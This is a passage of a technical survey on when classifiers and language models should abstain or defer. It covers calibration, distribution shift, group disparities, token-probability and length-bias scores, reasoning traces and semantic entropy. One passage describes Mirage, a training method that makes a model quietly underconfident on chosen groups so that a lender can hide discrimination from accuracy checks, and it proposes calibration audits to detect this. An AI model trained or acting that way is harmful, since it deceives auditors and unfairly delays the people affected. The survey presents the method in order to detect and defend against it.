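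Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is insufficient because the order can stay reversed at every temperature beyond the crossing point, and experiments provide better evidence that swaps are rare.

### Scores that change the order

The comparison covered four methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The baseline used the highest softmax probability, and the second method added temperature scaling. The third, self-adaptive training, changes the labels of doubtful examples during training and adds an "abstain" label. The fourth, a deep ensemble, averages the probabilities of five networks trained from different random starting points.

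Averaging the probabilities from several networks can separate inputs that one network scores the same. Suppose one of five networks gives label A a probability of 0.9 on two inputs. If the other four also give A 0.9 on the first input, the average is 0.9. If two of them give A only 0.1 on the second input and the other two give it 0.9, the average is 0.58.

The results below are averages over five runs, taken from Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the same study. The small network has two convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50 are standard image classifiers of increasing size. Lower is better for both measures.

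| Method | Small network: gap area | ECE | ResNet-18: gap area | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap area | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

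On the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all the calibration error but barely changed the gap. Self-adaptive training had a much higher calibration error there and a slightly smaller gap. The ensembles reduced the gap by 16% to 24%, but they required training and running five networks. Some of this reduction may again come from higher accuracy, because an ensemble usually makes fewer mistakes than one network.

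Measuring disagreement within a single training run takes less compute. In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025) save copies of one network as it trains and reject inputs on which the earlier copies disagree with the final network's answer. They report better trade-offs than previous methods on images, time series and regression, where the model predicts a number.

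Another approach is to train a second model to predict whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Rabanser and Papernot did this mainly as a diagnostic. They trained a small network on images held out from the classifier's training, using as input the 512 numbers ResNet-18 computes just before its label scores. If this network predicts mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does, those 512 numbers contain information about mistakes that is missing from the softmax probability.

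On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the predictor's advantage hardly changed as the classifier trained. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably over plain softmax confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed near its starting level for self-adaptive training and ensembles. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 car models, the ensemble was the only method for which it grew little. These results measure change since the first pass through the training data, so a value near zero doesn't prove that the predictor had no advantage. Still, they suggest that a learned predictor helps most when there are many similar categories.

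Small differences between methods also depend on the measure. Traub et al. (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the number of errors by all inputs, as Chow did, instead of by only the answered ones, and then averaging over coverage. For the ten-input example, this gives 0.10, the same as the training loss of Franc and colleagues. Traub et al. compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and this measure substantially changed the rankings on five.

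### When the inputs change

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) point out in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that most selective classification methods assume inputs after deployment come from the same distribution as the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested what happens when this assumption fails, using CIFAR-10C, which contains CIFAR-10 test photographs corrupted in 15 ways, including blur, noise, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. According to Rabanser's thesis, the gap area was 0.004 on clean images and 0.106 at the highest severity.

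Lower accuracy alone can't explain this increase. The damage also made the confidence score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. At the roughly 95% accuracy typical of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images, a gap area of 0.004 is about 8% of what a random order would give. A random order never has a gap area above 0.37, whatever the accuracy, so at the highest severity the gap area was at least 29% of the random one.

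The gap also grew on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, when the test images came from a different hospital than the training images. This change is more realistic than artificial fog, and a medical system is likely to encounter it. An operator who sets the threshold at one hospital and keeps it at another may get more high-confidence errors than expected.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

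An input can be hard because it fits several labels, or because the training data contained nothing like it. Softmax confidence is a reasonable guide to ambiguity, but it can fail completely on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs by weight, and its raw score for "dog" exceeds its score for "cat" by 0.5 for every kilogram above 8. An animal weighing 8 kg gets a confidence of 0.5, which is sensible if cats and dogs of that weight are equally common. For a 500 kg horse, the scores differ by 246, so the classifier answers "dog" with a confidence of almost exactly 1.

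The softmax divides a total probability of one among the listed labels, with no option for "none of these." High confidence therefore means only that one label scores well above the others, which can happen even when none of them fits. Training constrains the scores near the training examples, but far from them the scores continue whatever trend the network has learned.

One remedy is a novelty detector, which estimates how unlike the training data an input is. But a deployed system also has to reject familiar inputs that it would get wrong, and a novelty detector may be bad at that. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out of Distribution Data* (2022) found that existing detectors did not consistently match plain softmax confidence on the combined task. Its own method, which adds other information about the input to the softmax score, matched or beat plain softmax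 confidence across many kinds of unfamiliar data. Which method is best depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how harmful it is to accept one, so a benchmark with a fixed mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs may not predict performance elsewhere.

Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose rejecting an input only when the training data are insufficient. They distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and remains even with more data, from epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. Their system weights a range of possible models by how plausible each is given the training data. For each input, it estimates the regret, the extra loss it expects compared with a predictor that knows the true model, and rejects the input if the regret exceeds a set penalty for rejecting.

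Suppose two possible models remain, and consider two medical images. For the first image, both models give "benign" a probability of 0.6. Answering "benign" has a 40% chance of error, but knowing the true model would not help, so the regret is zero. For the second image, one model gives "benign" a probability of 1 and has a 60% chance of being the true model, while the other gives "malignant" a probability of 1. Answering "benign" again has a 40% chance of error, but someone who knew the true model would never be wrong, so the regret is 0.4. The average probability of "benign" is 0.6 for both images, so a threshold on it would treat them alike.

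Franc and Paplham illustrate the new rule with a regression problem whose inputs cluster around zero, where the outputs are very noisy. The noise is low only well below zero, where inputs hardly ever occur. With a rejection cost of 1, the classical rule with full knowledge answers only for inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3, a range that contains fewer than one input in a thousand. After ten training examples, the new rule answers near the middle of the data and rejects inputs far from it.

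This rule deliberately accepts ambiguous inputs, even those with a high chance of error, so it doesn't suit an operator who wants few mistakes. It fits better when rejected inputs go to a specialist or larger model with more knowledge, since neither can remove randomness. Franc and Paplham describe it as, to their knowledge, the first principled framework for finding inputs with insufficient training data. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy of answering only when all remaining rules give the same answer already did this in the special case without noise. Both methods depend on the candidate models. If all of them extend the same wrong trend to the horse, they will all classify it as a dog.

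### Unequal effects on groups

A confidence threshold can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that abstention can widen existing differences in accuracy between groups. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) links the effect to spurious correlations, which are patterns that help on most of the training data but mislead on part of it. A classifier that relies on such a pattern can make confident mistakes on the affected group, and a threshold lets these through.

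Here is an invented case with 1,000 people in group A and 100 in group B:

| | Answered without threshold | Accuracy | Answered with threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 90% | 800 | 97.5% |
| Group B | 100 | 60% | 60 | 50% |
| Everyone | 1,100 | 87.3% | 860 | 94.2% |

The threshold removes 80 of the 100 errors in group A. In group B, it removes only 10 of the 40 errors, along with 30 correct answers. The accuracy gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 47.5, but an operator who looks only at the bottom row sees an improvement.

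Jones and colleagues also found that abstention can work well if the classifier is equally accurate on all groups before it abstains. They got closer to equal accuracy with group distributionally robust optimization, a training method that focuses on the group with the highest loss. How to train such models without much extra information, such as the group of each training example, was still an open problem. Groups with equal accuracy could also still differ in coverage. In the invented case, the system withholds an answer from 20% of group A and 40% of group B, and each of those people may face a delay or an extra review. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting the parts of the gap separately for each group.

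An institution could also cause such differences on purpose. Rabanser's thesis describes a lender that avoids openly refusing certain applicants by training its model to be uncertain about them, which sends them to a long review. The training method, Mirage, lowers the model's confidence on chosen inputs but keeps the correct label slightly more probable than any other. With two labels, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4. A system with a threshold of 0.7 would then abstain on everyone in the chosen group, even though almost all its answers would have been correct, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

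Measuring calibration exposes understated confidence, because answers with a stated confidence of 0.6 are right far more than 60% of the time. The thesis proposes that an auditor measure the calibration error on a reference dataset that includes people like those affected. A cryptographic proof would show that the scores come from the deployed model without revealing its parameters. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so failing the audit is a reason to investigate further but does not prove discrimination.

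## Measuring confidence in generated text from token probabilities

A language model gives a probability for each token in an answer, but not for the answer as a whole. A system must therefore combine the token probabilities into a single confidence score that it can compare with a threshold. This score must be comparable across short and long answers, and no simple formula achieves this well on every task.

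### Sums, averages and quantiles

The closest equivalent to a label's probability is the probability of the whole answer. For an input $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad p_i = P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each factor $p_i$ is the probability of one token given the input and all the tokens before it. The product is the chance that the model would write exactly this text if it drew every token at random from its distributions. No factor exceeds one, so an extra token never raises the product and nearly always lowers it. Very long products are also too small for a computer to store, so in practice one adds logarithms, which keeps the answers in the same order:

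$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i, \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Averaging the token log-probabilities removes the automatic penalty for length. The exponential of this average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the $n$th root of their product for a text of $n$ tokens.

Quantiles of the token probabilities are a third option. If the tokens are sorted from least to most probable, the $\alpha$-quantile is the probability of the token a fraction $\alpha$ of the way through the list, so the 0-quantile is the minimum and the 0.5-quantile is the median.

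These scores can disagree completely, as three invented answers show:

| Answer | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | 0.8-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens at 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Thirty tokens at 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 29 tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

A system that uses the sum defers the answer with the doubtful name first and the three-token answer last. With the average, it defers the three-token answer first. With the minimum, it defers the answer with the doubtful name first and the uniform thirty-token answer last. With the 0.8-quantile, it defers the three-token answer first and the answer with the doubtful name last, because nearly all the other tokens in that answer are close to certain.

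If the user asked for the name, the third answer is the one to defer. The sum ranks it lowest here only because the other long answer is short enough. If that answer had 63 tokens at 0.97 each, its product would be 0.147, and the system would defer it before the third answer, whose product is 0.149. The average fails to single out the third answer because the 29 easy tokens dilute the hard one. In a three-token answer with the other two tokens at 0.99, the same name at 0.2 would give a geometric mean of 0.58, so the same guess scores much higher in a full sentence.

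### Opposite length biases

In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of these scores as deferral rules. They used FLAN-T5, a family of Google models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and mainly tested a cascade from the Base model to Large, the next size up. They summarised each deferral curve by the area under it, which is the system's average quality over deferral rates from 0% to 100%. For random deferral, this average is halfway between the quality of the two models.

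The table gives the change in area relative to random deferral. The lengths are those of the reference answers.

| Task | Mean length (tokens) | Sum | Average | Minimum | 0.8-quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 1.0 | +1.2% | +1.2% | +1.2% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.9 | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.0 | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
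| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | 12.2 | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French-to-English translation | 35.3 | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

On IMDb every answer is one token long, so the simple scores agree. MNLI is also a classification task, but the scores diverge because its labels have different numbers of tokens. On TriviaQA, the sum does 13% worse than random deferral and the average does slightly better than random. On the Swahili questions, the sum is the best score and the average does worse than random.

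These percentages exaggerate the differences. Random deferral on TriviaQA has an area of only 0.084, meaning the two models get about 8% of the questions right on average, and using the sum lowers that average by 1.1 percentage points. On the Swahili test, which has 499 questions, the sum gains 1.5 points.

To find the cause, Gupta and colleagues compared each score with output length on French-to-English translation. The system mostly deferred long translations when it used the sum, and deferred too many short ones when it used the average. An ideal rule, which defers where the larger model's translation is better by the most, also deferred long outputs more often, but the tendency was weaker than with the sum. Many of the longest translations repeated a phrase over and over, so length is some indication of quality, but the sum gives it too much weight.

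The average log probability favours long outputs because later tokens tend to be easier to predict. Gupta and colleagues saw this in FLAN-T5, and *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) measured it in other generated text, where the average rose by roughly 0.15 for every ten tokens after about the twentieth.

Different quantiles detect different failures. The minimum picked out translations with repetitions or symbols for unknown characters, which contain some very improbable tokens, and the 0.8-quantile picked out short, uncertain translations. No quantile worked everywhere. The 0.4-quantile, for example, gained 4.8% on TriviaQA but lost 9.0% on the Swahili questions. The best choice also depends on the model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared five token-probability scores on eight newer models, and the minimum came first on TriviaQA. It had tied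 for last on that dataset when the model was FLAN-T5.

### A deferral rule learned from quantiles

Since each score works on some tasks and fails on others, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network to combine them. Its inputs are a fixed set of quantiles of the small model's token probabilities, plus the sum and the average. Quantiles give the network the same number of inputs however long the answer is. The network worked poorly in many cases when given the raw probabilities, padded with zeros to equal length, because the tenth token of one answer doesn't correspond to the tenth token of another.

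The training label is 1 if the large model is right and the small model is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The network therefore learns to predict whether deferring will help, rather than whether the small model has made a mistake. For translation, it learns to predict the difference in quality between the two models' outputs.

This learned rule was the most consistent method, but it did much worse than the sum on two of the three TyDiQA languages. It gained 5.2% on the Swahili questions, compared with 9.7% for the sum, and 2.2% on the Indonesian questions, compared with 7.4%. Gupta and colleagues say the rule loses only minimally where another score is better, which understates these two gaps. The gaps may be partly because these datasets had about 3,600 training examples each, compared with 10,000 for TriviaQA.

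They also gave the network embeddings, the vectors a model computes internally. One was the small model's final embedding, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The other was the large model's embedding of the first token, taken after the first layer of its decoder, the part that writes the output. With both, the gain on TriviaQA rose from 15.5% to 19.6%. On the first round of ANLI, a harder version of the MNLI task, it rose from 6.6% to 12.5%. The embeddings didn't help with French-to-English translation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token is very informative about a one-word answer, while in longer outputs the important token may come later.

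Using the large model's embedding requires extra computation. FLAN-T5 reads the entire input with a separate encoder before its decoder starts, so the system has to run the large model's encoder even for inputs it doesn't defer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this "non-trivial cost", which reduces the savings the cascade is meant to provide.

### Correcting for length

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found the same opposite biases in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta. Longer outputs looked less certain by the whole-sequence probability, and more certain by perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean. They propose fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, then using each answer's distance from the line as its score:

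$$u'(y) = u(y) - (\alpha n + \beta)$$

Here $u(y)$ is the original uncertainty, such as the negative sum of log probabilities, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Suppose the fitted line predicts an uncertainty of $0.03n + 0.2$. The three-token answer from the first table has an uncertainty of 0.67 and a predicted uncertainty of 0.29, so it scores 0.38. The line predicts 1.10 for both thirty-token answers. The uniform one has an uncertainty of 0.91 and scores −0.19, while the one with the doubtful name has an uncertainty of 1.90 and scores 0.80. The system now defers the answer with the doubtful name first, then the short answer.

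Removing the whole effect of length is right only if length is unrelated to quality. Vashurin and colleagues found that the two are largely unrelated in translation, where the source text mostly determines the length. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, longer solutions were more often wrong because harder problems need more steps. For such tasks, they fit a second line relating quality to length on labelled examples and add that trend back in. They report consistent improvements on translation, summarisation and maths.

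*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls dividing by length an ad hoc solution and presents TokenSAR as an alternative. TokenSAR weights each token's log probability by its relevance to the meaning of the answer, which a separate language model estimates. If the name in the third answer carried half the total relevance, the answer's weighted geometric mean would be 0.45 instead of 0.94.

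Answer length can also distort experiments that compare confidence scores. Many of these experiments grade answers automatically by word overlap with a reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches. This correct answer scores 0.29 on the usual overlap measure (ROUGE-L F1) and is marked wrong under the common pass mark of 0.5. The sum of token log-probabilities also penalises long answers, so it appears to have detected an error.

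In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that a bias shared by the confidence score and the grader systematically distorts AUROC. They then tested eight confidence scores with seven graders on four models and four datasets. Answer length alone was competitive with real confidence scores under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last under language-model graders. Grades from language models also matched human judgments most closely on 450 answers. Older results that favour the sum may therefore be partly due to the grading.

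### What a token probability measures

In Chow's setting, exact probabilities guarantee the best possible decisions because they describe which character is on the paper. A language model is trained to predict text, so its exact probabilities would describe which words come next in documents like those it learned from. If seven in ten documents that answer a question repeat the same misconception, a perfect predictor gives the misconception a probability of 0.7 and the truth 0.3, and a system with a threshold of 0.6 would return the misconception.

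A true statement can also get a low probability because its wording is unusual or because different wordings of the same claim divide the probability between them.

Each token's probability also depends on what the model has already written. Once the model has named the wrong city as someone's birthplace, the matching country is easy to predict, and so are further sentences that fit the mistake. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the likelihood of a sequence from the probability that it is correct, because an answer can be very likely given the faulty reasoning that led to it.

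### Answer tokens after a reasoning trace

This matters most for models that reason at length before they answer. The reasoning, or trace, can run to thousands of tokens while the final answer is a single number, so a score has to use either the few answer tokens or the whole trace.

Reasoning makes the answer tokens predictable whether the answer is right or wrong. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this in models that answer questions about images. They scored rankings on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. The score they ranked by was the product of the answer-token probabilities, and the questions came from MathVista, a set of visual maths problems:

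| Model | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, answering directly | 63.6% | 0.432 |
| The same model, told to reason first | 70.4% | 0.219 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 |

The most accurate model's confidence score was almost useless for deciding when to abstain. The drop was smaller on the MMMU-Pro-Vision benchmark, where the score fell from 0.450 to 0.357 for the model trained to reason.

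They explain this by saying that the model settles on an answer in the trace before formally giving it, so the final tokens only repeat it. To test this, they took 3,900 traces that mentioned the predicted answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The test used OK-VQA, whose questions have short open answers that are easy to find in a trace. The trend was similar on MathVista, but random masking did a lot of damage there, so masking may also remove parts of the calculation.

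Reasoning can reverse the sign of the score's weight in a rule that predicts whether an answer is correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the language model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, using the same parameters, and fitted a linear rule that predicts correctness from six signals. The log probability of the answer tokens got a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so with reasoning on, a higher log probability lowered the predicted chance that the answer was correct. Because the rule also includes five other signals, these weights don't show that log probability alone would be higher for wrong answers. With the 32-billion-parameter version, the weight was negative in both modes.

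### Scoring the whole trace

Ma and colleagues compared confidence scores computed from the answer tokens with scores computed from the whole output, using five open-weight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets of maths problems. They left out proprietary models because these don't give the necessary access to token probabilities. The plain average of token probabilities had a lower calibration error over the whole output than over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The geometric mean was also better over the whole output, with a few exceptions.

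In some of these cases, the answer tokens' probabilities were almost uninformative. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode solved 95.8% of the GSM8K problems, and the calibration error of its answer tokens was 0.042. On GSMHard, a harder version, it solved 81.0% and the error was 0.190. In both cases accuracy and error add up to 1, as happens when a score assigns nearly every answer a confidence of 1.

The average token probability over the whole output isn't a reliable estimate of correctness either. For Llama 3.1 8B, its calibration error was 0.053 on GSM8K, where the model's accuracy was 82%, and 0.457 on GSMHard, where accuracy was 35%. These figures suggest that the score was too high throughout GSMHard, in which case it averaged about 0.8 on both datasets. It would then have looked well calibrated on GSM8K mainly because the typical token probability happened to be close to the model's accuracy.

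An average over thousands of tokens can also hide a short passage where the reasoning breaks down. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, designed a method called DeepConf to find such passages. It first computes a confidence for each position $i$ from the $k$ most probable tokens there:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Higher values of this measure indicate more confidence, despite the minus sign. With $k = 2$, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give 2.3, because the second token is so improbable, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

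DeepConf averages $C_i$ over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A trace's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of its window averages, or the average over its final 2,048 tokens. Suppose $C_i$ is 17 throughout a trace of 20,000 tokens except in one stretch of 2,048 tokens, where it is 9. The overall average is 16.2, which looks normal, but the lowest window average is 9.

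Fu and colleagues used these scores to keep the most confident 10% of 512 traces for each problem, then took a vote among their answers. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, selecting traces by the score for the final tokens raised accuracy to 99.9%, from 97.0% for a vote of all traces. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same procedure lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. It raised the accuracy of a smaller model, DeepSeek-8B, from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT and hardly changed that of Qwen3-32B. Even the improvements don't show that the score is suitable for abstaining, because a threshold for abstaining requires comparing confidence between problems, and this procedure only compares traces for the same problem.

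### Confidence or length?

The lowest window may mostly measure how long a trace is. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, generated 16 traces for each of 500 maths problems with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem:

| Score | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
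| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once the effect of length was removed, the ranking was no better than chance on either benchmark. A longer trace has more windows, so the lowest confidence among them tends to be lower even if the reasoning is no worse. Mallappa checked this within single traces. When the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest window's confidence fell by 0.74 on MATH500, but by only 0.15 when the tokens of the same traces were shuffled. In real traces, confidence drifts slowly up and down, and averaging over a window doesn't smooth this out.

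This result comes from one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Many traces were also shorter than one window. The result does mean that a score of this kind needs to be compared with length alone, but it doesn't refute the findings of Fu and colleagues, who tested larger models on harder problems.

Answer length alone can be a strong score. Across Althoubi's eight models, it reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on competition maths, where hard problems lead to long answers, and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. Other signals can work mainly because they track length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but only 0.474 once Althoubi had removed the effect of length. Length also transferred badly, and its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when Althoubi moved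 from MATH-500 to other benchmarks. *U-Space* (2026) adds that right and wrong answers overlap too much in length to judge an individual answer this way.

Some newer methods use more of the trace than its lowest point. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats the uncertainty at each token as a time series and finds that its shape strongly predicts whether the final answer to a maths or logic problem is right. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) counts the tokens at which two models' distributions strongly disagree. In a cascade, running the second model adds computation for every input, including those the system doesn't defer.

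## Measuring confidence by comparing several sampled answers

A language model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Confidence scores based on token probabilities are then lower, even though all three answers mean the same thing. A system can avoid this by sampling several answers and checking whether their meanings agree.

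### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero if one outcome has all the probability, and $\ln n$ if $n$ outcomes are equally likely.

The system first samples several answers from the same model, usually ten. It then groups answers that entail each other, which means that if either one is true, the other must be true too. A separate language model checks this for each pair, and it sees the question along with both answers because "Paris" on its own doesn't state anything. Finally, the system adds up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each group $C$ and computes the entropy over the groups:

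$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{s \in C} P(s \mid x), \qquad \text{SE}(x) = -\sum_C P(C \mid x)\,\ln P(C \mid x)$$

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They normalise each answer's probability for length and rescale the group totals to add up to one. They also offer a discrete variant, which uses each group's share of the samples as its probability. This variant performed about as well, and it works when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

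Suppose a model gives five answers to a question: "Paris" in three different wordings, and "Lyon" twice in identical words. There are four distinct strings, three with a share of 0.2 and one with 0.4, but only two meanings, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4:

$$\text{over strings: } -3 \times 0.2 \ln 0.2 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 1.33$$
$$\text{over meanings: } -0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 = 0.67$$

If all five answers had been "Paris" in five different wordings, the entropy over strings would have risen to $\ln 5 = 1.61$ and the entropy over meanings would have dropped to zero. A system using the entropy over strings would therefore withhold this unanimous answer before the disputed one. Higher entropy means lower confidence, so the confidence score is the negative of the entropy.

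The system only has to compare each new answer with one member of each existing group, so it can group ten answers with fewer comparisons than the 45 needed to check every pair. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied text.

Some mistakes are hard to avoid when a system groups answers by whether they entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the system put the two answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

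### How well semantic entropy detects errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open-weight models, at up to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the groups reached 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed 3.9 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how much the samples vary, and were best at 0.5. At lower temperatures the samples were too similar to reveal other possible answers, and at higher ones the model made more mistakes.

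The *Nature* experiments covered six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five datasets, which contained trivia, biomedical questions, Google searches, questions based on Wikipedia and elementary maths problems. For each of 400 test questions per dataset, the researchers sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at low temperature, which GPT-4 judged correct or incorrect. The table gives the average over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

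| Confidence score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings, normalised for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy also needs no labelled examples, unlike the trained classifier, which performed worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

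Later results are less favourable to semantic entropy. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven confidence scores on short factual questions answered by four newer models, with people judging whether each answer was correct. Across 12 combinations of model and question set, five different scores came first at least once, but semantic entropy never did. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.76, while the model's stated confidence reached 0.92. Each combination had only about 100 answers, so small differences between scores may be due to chance. But semantic entropy's wide lead in the *Nature* experiments doesn't seem to carry over to every newer model and type of question.

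### Agreement as a simpler score

A simpler score is the share of samples that agree with the answer. It builds on self-consistency, which Wang et al. introduced in 2022 as a way to choose an answer by sampling several and taking a majority vote. In the example above, "Paris" scores 0.6 and "Lyon" scores 0.4. Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question, so it is 0.67 whichever answer the system returns.

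Agreement doesn't measure how the other samples are distributed. If six of ten samples give one answer, agreement is 0.6 whether the other four all give the same alternative or four different ones. Semantic entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

With few samples, agreement can take only a few values. Four samples that choose between two labels can split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, so the winning label scores 1, 0.75 or 0.5, and the operator has at most three thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) shows that having so few values can mislead researchers who compare scores by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This curve plots accuracy on the answered inputs against the share of inputs withheld. By convention, accuracy is 100% when the system withholds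 everything.

The area under the curve depends on how the curve is filled in between the available thresholds. Suppose again that a model is right 70% of the time and every answer gets the same score, so the operator can only answer everything or nothing. A straight line from 70% to 100% gives an area of 0.85, which wrongly implies that the operator could raise accuracy by withholding some of the inputs. A step that stays at 70% until the next real threshold gives 0.70, the same as ranking the answers at random.

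Merdjanovska and colleagues tested five confidence scores with Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets. When the points on each curve were joined with straight lines, agreement among four samples had the largest area under the curve, 0.808. When they were joined with steps, agreement had the smallest area, 0.683, compared with 0.652 for random confidence values. The probability of the label token has so many distinct values that its area was 0.723 either way. More samples would give agreement more distinct values, but would take more compute.

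### The cost of repeated sampling

Repeated sampling can cancel out the computation a cascade saves. If a small model needs 20% of the large model's computation per answer, one answer and four extra samples take as much computation as one answer from the large model. With ten extra samples, the system uses 2.2 times as much before it defers any input. The actual multiple is smaller when the question is long and the answers are short, because the system can process the question once and reuse the result.

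Extra computation may also improve accuracy more when it goes to a larger model than to repeated answers from the same one. *JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) studied small models that choose a label from a list in a single step. On 250 customer requests with 150 possible labels, one pass of the smallest model got 64.4% right. A second pass with the labels in a different order doubled the cost and raised accuracy to 65.2%. Deferring the least certain 10% of requests to a larger model raised it to 71.2% at 1.5 times the cost of a single pass. In wider tests, the second pass did reduce calibration error by two thirds. These models don't write text, but the paper also tested a majority vote over sixteen samples from a generative model, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of a single pass.

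*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small classifier to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state. Training requires sampled answers, but the system can then estimate the entropy for new questions without sampling.

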